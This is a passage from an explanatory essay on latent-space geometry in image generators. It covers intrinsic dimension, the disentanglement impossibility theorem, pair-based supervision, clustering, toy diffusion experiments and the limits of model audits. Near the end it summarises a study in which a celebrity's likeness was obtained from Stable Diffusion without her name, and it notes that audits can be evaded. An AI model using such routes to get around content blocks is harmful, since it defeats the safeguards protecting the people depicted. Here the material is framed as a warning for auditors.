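The intrinsic dimension is still 2. Any smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse preserves intrinsic dimension, because its derivative at each point is an invertible matrix, which maps $d$ independent tangent directions to $d$ independent tangent directions. In this example, even much more detailed measurements would not detect the change. Both steps preserve areas and distances from the centre, so the new latents have exactly the same round Gaussian distribution as the old ones, with the same principal components, nearest-neighbour distances and score at every noise level.

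Of the four meanings of "interpretable", then, dimension bears only on whether the structure is simple.

Relabelling the coordinates is guaranteed to preserve only the ideal intrinsic dimension. For example, dividing the hue coordinate by 1,000 leaves the intrinsic dimension at 2, but an estimator working at a noise level of 0.1 would then return about 1.

### The disentanglement theorem

Researchers have no agreed formal definition of disentanglement, but they call a latent disentangled when a change in one underlying factor, such as hue, changes only one of the latent's numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that it is impossible to tell from images alone which latent is disentangled.

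Their theorem takes a latent $z$ with $d>1$ coordinates and a density that is a product, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, so that the coordinates are independent. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq0\quad\text{for every }i\text{ and }j,$$

at almost every point $u$. In other words, each new number depends on all the old ones.

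The proof builds such a function. The function first replaces each coordinate with its percentile, which spreads it evenly between 0 and 1, and then converts the percentiles to Gaussian values. The resulting distribution is the same in every direction, so a rotation that mixes all the axes leaves it unchanged. After the rotation, the function reverses the first two steps to return to the original distribution. For example, suppose size and hue are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A disc of size 0.9 and hue 0.5 has Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45° makes them 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.82. A disc with size and hue both 0.5 keeps its values. Changing only the size from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore moves both new coordinates from 0.5 to 0.82, even though they are again independent and uniform.

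A decoder that first applies the inverse of $f$ produces the same images with the same frequencies as the original decoder. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the two generators, so any latent representation it finds must be entangled with respect to the latent variables of at least one of them.

The theorem assumes independent coordinates with a density and places no restriction on the decoder. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent coordinates but do not prove one. The starting noise of a diffusion model meets the theorem's assumption because its coordinates are independent Gaussians. One could rotate the noise, build the opposite rotation into the sampler, and get the same images.

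Someone who studies a trained generator can examine the network itself as well as images, and can find the directions to which the network responds. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does imply that the training images alone did not determine those directions. Another network could fit the images equally well with different ones.

### Inductive bias, pairs and interventions

One reply is that real images and real networks are not arbitrary. A convolutional network, for instance, has a built-in preference, or inductive bias, for treating neighbouring positions alike, which rules out most rotations of the pixel grid. Locatello and colleagues accept this reply in principle but point out that the biases have to suit both the model and the data.

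"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested how much the biases of existing methods affect disentanglement. The study trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, six strengths of regularisation, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed. Good and bad runs could not be told apart without labels. When the settings that scored best on one data set and measure were used on a different data set and measure, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 55% of trials.

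These were small models of toy images with ten latent numbers, so the percentages are a poor guide to Stable Diffusion. They do show that a disentangled latent from one training run is weak evidence that the method will produce another. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so whether a latent counts as disentangled depends partly on which measure is used.

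A better reply is to train on more information than single images contain. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020), the model learns from pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. If two discs have the same size but different hues, only $h$ differs between them in the original latent, whereas both $a$ and $b$ usually differ in the scrambled one. A training method that requires some numbers to stay the same within each pair can therefore rule out the scrambled latent.

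The paper treats each pair as an intervention, in which some factors keep their values and the rest are drawn again. It proves that any model that matches the distribution of pairs must give each factor its own latent number, up to the order of the numbers and a rescaling of each. The proof needs several conditions:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and the map from factors to images is smooth with a smooth inverse.
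- The number of factors that change is fixed and known, though not which ones.
- For every factor, two random pairs have some chance of having only that factor in common among the ones they share.
- The data are unlimited.

In practice, the learning algorithm has to estimate how many factors changed in each pair. Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one of them photographs of a robot, and report that pairs were still enough to learn disentangled latents reliably.

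The interpretability claims a model can support depend on the kind of image pairs used to train it. According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), pairs that share a chosen factor guarantee consistency, meaning that the factor stays fixed as long as its own latent does. Pairs that differ only in that factor guarantee restrictiveness, meaning that changing its latent changes nothing else. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) instead uses a person's judgments of how similar two images are in the factor of interest, so the supervision also reflects that person's idea of what the factor is.

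For a text-to-image model, one could make pairs by keeping the starting noise and changing one word of the prompt. Such pairs probably don't meet the conditions, because a new word can change several things at once. Even when pairs do separate the factors, someone still has to look at the images to decide that one number represents "hue", and then change that number, as in the tests of directions above, to see whether the hue of the image changes.

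### Clusters change with the distance

Dimension survives relabelling and therefore can't pick out meaningful axes. Clusters have the opposite weakness, because even a mild relabelling can change them.

Suppose the discs come in four kinds, small or large and red or blue, centred at ±1 on the size and hue axes. If the hue axis is stretched by a factor of 2, splitting the discs by hue lowers their average squared distance from their group's centre by 4, while splitting them by size lowers it by 1. So k-means with two groups separates red from blue. If the size axis is stretched instead, k-means separates small from large. Neither grouping is wrong, since the pictures are the same.

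A smooth relabelling can also even out a sparse region or create one. If disc sizes form two humps with few discs in between, replacing each size by its percentile spreads the discs evenly and the humps disappear. Reversing that step turns an even spread into two humps. A relabelling cannot close a completely empty gap, but it can make the gap too narrow to detect with 5,000 samples. Whether the latents form clear clusters therefore depends partly on how distance between them is measured.

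Yan and colleagues argue that the ordinary distance between two starting noises is a poor guide to whether the resulting pictures have the same meaning. They instead define the length of a small step in the noise as the size of the change it makes in the picture's semantic features.

Relabelling the latents does not change this distance, because the images stay the same. But like the semantic dimension, it depends on the choice of feature extractor, so a claim about clusters should come with results under at least two distance measures.

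### A sheet in disorder

In a toy model, researchers can know the true factors and observe the geometry as it forms. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, trained small diffusion models to draw one soft bump on a 32 × 32 pixel image, given the bump's horizontal position x and vertical position y as inputs. Only these positions varied between the training images, so the models had exactly two factors to represent.

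Liang and colleagues placed the bumps in the training images on a regular grid with a spacing of 0.1 to 1 pixel, and trained every model for 320,000 steps. At regular intervals, they generated 500 images and recorded the activations of one U-Net layer. They avoided the bottleneck because its signal was weak in most runs. They used UMAP to reduce each set of activations to three numbers, and linear regression to test how well those numbers predicted x and y. They counted an image as correct if the bump was within one pixel of the requested place in both x and y.

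The models went through three phases:

| Phase | Activations | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| A | No visible structure | No bump, several bumps, or one in the wrong place |
| B | A roughly two-dimensional sheet, in disorder | One bump, in the wrong place |
| C | A two-dimensional sheet, ordered by position | One bump, in the right place |

In phase B, the sheet already had as many dimensions as there were factors, but neighbouring points on it did not correspond to neighbouring bump positions. This is worse than the twisted latent of the disc generator, where small moves at least make small changes. A researcher who estimated the dimension might have got 2, the correct answer, in both phase B and phase C. The estimate would not have shown that the model was still putting its bumps in the wrong places in phase B, or that it later stopped.

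Liang and colleagues judged the sheet's dimension from UMAP plots, which can distort shapes, and ran no dimension estimator. They also kept the best of three seeds for each setting, and for some settings and seeds an ordered sheet never formed. The regression is better evidence of order than of dimension, because it compares the activations with the true positions. The regression results closely tracked the accuracy of the images.

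Next, Liang and colleagues tested whether the model learned x and y separately. Denser grids had led to faster learning, so they made the grid dense in x, with a spacing of 0.1, and sparse in y, with a spacing of 0.5 or 1. If the model learned them separately, it should have learned x faster. Instead, it was generally more accurate in y, and the regression scores for x and y rose and fell together. This suggested to them that the representation might be coupled, with x and y learned jointly.

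That inference is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Two separate representations could improve together simply because they share a network and a training schedule. The network also had far fewer distinct positions to learn in the sparse direction, which may explain the higher accuracy in y.

### Two circles or a doughnut

*How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024), a follow-up by much of the same group, revised that reading. Liang, Liu and colleagues point out that a flat sheet can't show whether a model encodes x and y on two separate lines or in a single joint map of all positions, because both form a plane.

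They therefore joined the left edge of the image to the right and the top to the bottom, so that a bump leaving on one side returned on the other. The horizontal and vertical positions then each run around a circle, and the two circles together make a torus. If the model represents each circle in its own plane, the result is a Clifford torus, which needs four linear dimensions. A joint representation could fit in three, as the surface of a doughnut. Both surfaces have an intrinsic dimension of 2, so an ideal estimator of intrinsic dimension would return 2 for either.

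Several other measurements could tell them apart. A topological test, which counts separate pieces, loops and cavities, confirmed that the activations formed a torus. Their participation ratio rose during training and settled at about 7, above the maximum of 3 for a doughnut, and the first four principal components stood out. Liang and colleagues also compared the planes in which the activations move when only x or only y changes. The planes for x were mostly at right angles to those for y, as in a Clifford torus, so the model represented the two positions separately.

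In a Clifford torus, the plane for x is the same for every value of y, but in the model, the planes for x at different values of y were almost at right angles to one another. The study concludes that the model represents positions more like overlapping categories than points on a continuous scale, which also explains why the participation ratio exceeded 4.

The model's behaviour fits this account. A model with separate factors but no continuous scale should combine familiar values in new ways but do poorly on values it has never seen. To test this, Liang and colleagues trained models to draw a vertical and a horizontal stripe that cross, withholding all crossings with x or y between 13 and 19. When one coordinate was familiar and the other unseen, the models placed the familiar one accurately and the unseen one poorly. When both were unseen, they placed both poorly. Adding single stripes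 at every position to the training images corrected the placement in every case. Training only on single stripes did not work, because the models then drew only one of the two stripes.

This experiment is probably the best case for geometry in this area. The measurements ruled out a torus and matched a particular pattern of success and failure. However, the torus tests and the stripe tests used different models, and the study only assumes that both encode position the same way. The model also received x and y as separate inputs, which a photograph doesn't provide.

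Separate factors are not enough for control either. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a plain image decoder perfectly disentangled inputs, with different units for the x and y coordinates of a bump. The training set left out bumps in the central square but included every x and every y elsewhere. Given coordinates inside the square, the decoder usually drew several bumps, as if overlaying training images that matched in x or in y.

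To see where the separation was lost, they computed how each layer's output changes with x and with y, and scored how close the two changes are to a right angle:

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}.$$

Here $g_{xy}$ is the inner product of the two changes, and $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are their squared lengths. The score is 1 when the changes are at a right angle, and it declined through the layers. The decoder succeeded on the missing square only after modifications to its architecture or training images forced it to turn x and y into separate patterns of pixels. Correctly naming every axis of a latent may therefore not be enough to predict what the model does with a new combination.

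### Ruling out, searching and flagging

The bump experiments suggest using geometry to test hypotheses precise enough that a measured shape could show them to be false. For example, $k$ smooth sliders can reach a set of at most $k$ dimensions. If a generator's images vary along 55 independent dimensions, ten such sliders cannot cover them all, however the sliders are labelled. Applying this test to Stable Diffusion would require a reliable lower bound on the dimension, which the neighbour-based estimates do not provide.

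Geometry can also narrow a search, though identifying what the search finds takes other evidence. A Jacobian picks out a few dozen sensitive directions from 16,384, so people need to inspect only those. For the toy circles that Skierś and colleagues studied, the estimated dimension was two higher than expected, and following up the extra two dimensions revealed changes that had no counterpart in the training data. An unusually low local dimension can flag an image that the model may have memorised, which a search of the training set can then confirm or rule out.

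### Three claims

The table sets three claims that people might make about an image generator against the evidence each one needs:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What existing evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "The latent space has about 70 dimensions" | A named array, step and set of images; a stable count over a stated range of scales; tests of the method on data of known dimension | Two neighbour methods gave 55 to 85 for single prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
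| "The model organizes images by concept" | Groups that survive a change of distance and match people's labels on unprompted images; interventions that change the picture as predicted | Some activations carry information about concepts, and some directions change them |
| "We can audit the model by its latent regions" | All of the above, plus the share of unwanted images that the regions miss, including under deliberate evasion and after the model changes | Some measurements can flag particular problems for people to check |

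The claim that the latent space has 70 dimensions is the most modest, but it still needs rewording. It should say that the final VAE latents for one prompt gave an estimate of 70 dimensions with 5,000 images. At a finer scale, the same kind of array can have thousands of dimensions. Even if 70 were exactly right, it would not show whether the latents have 70 separate controls or whether those controls are mixed together.

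The word "organizes" in the claim about concepts is doubtful because it suggests that concepts determine which images lie close together. The gender test by Zeng and colleagues shows only that the bottleneck contains information about whom the model will draw, and when Yang and colleagues clustered raw activations, the clusters barely matched bird species. It would be safer to specify the concept, the array and the distance measure.

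An audit needs the most support, because it depends on what lies outside the flagged regions as well as inside them. Checking every region is infeasible, since cutting each of 70 dimensions in half already gives about $10^{21}$ regions. Sampling is feasible but can't rule out unwanted images. If an auditor generates 10,000 images and finds none that are unwanted, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the auditor's mix of prompts, and someone trying to evade the audit would choose others.

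*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) illustrates the problem of other routes. Fraser tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw Marilyn Monroe without using her name or any photograph of her. He described features such as platinum blonde curls and a beauty mark, selected the closest results, and used them to train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights. In the first round, 9 of 111 images came close to the target. He repeated the cycle, and the share rose to about 70% in the third round, then fell to 53% in the fourth. The altered model often drew similar faces even for the prompt "portrait of a woman, studio photography".

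Fraser describes this as steering towards an "identity basin" in latent space. The evidence for a basin is weak, because he selected the training images by hand, used ten seeds per condition in the later tests, and measured the similarity of the finished faces, not the latents. His results support two narrower warnings for auditors. Some descriptions still produce much the same face after a name is blocked, and a small add-on can change what a harmless prompt produces, so an audit of the original model does not cover the altered one.

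A defensible audit claim would be limited to one detector, one version of the model and one kind of unwanted image, such as copies of images from a known training set. It would also give the detector's miss and false-alarm rates on prompts its developers had not seen.
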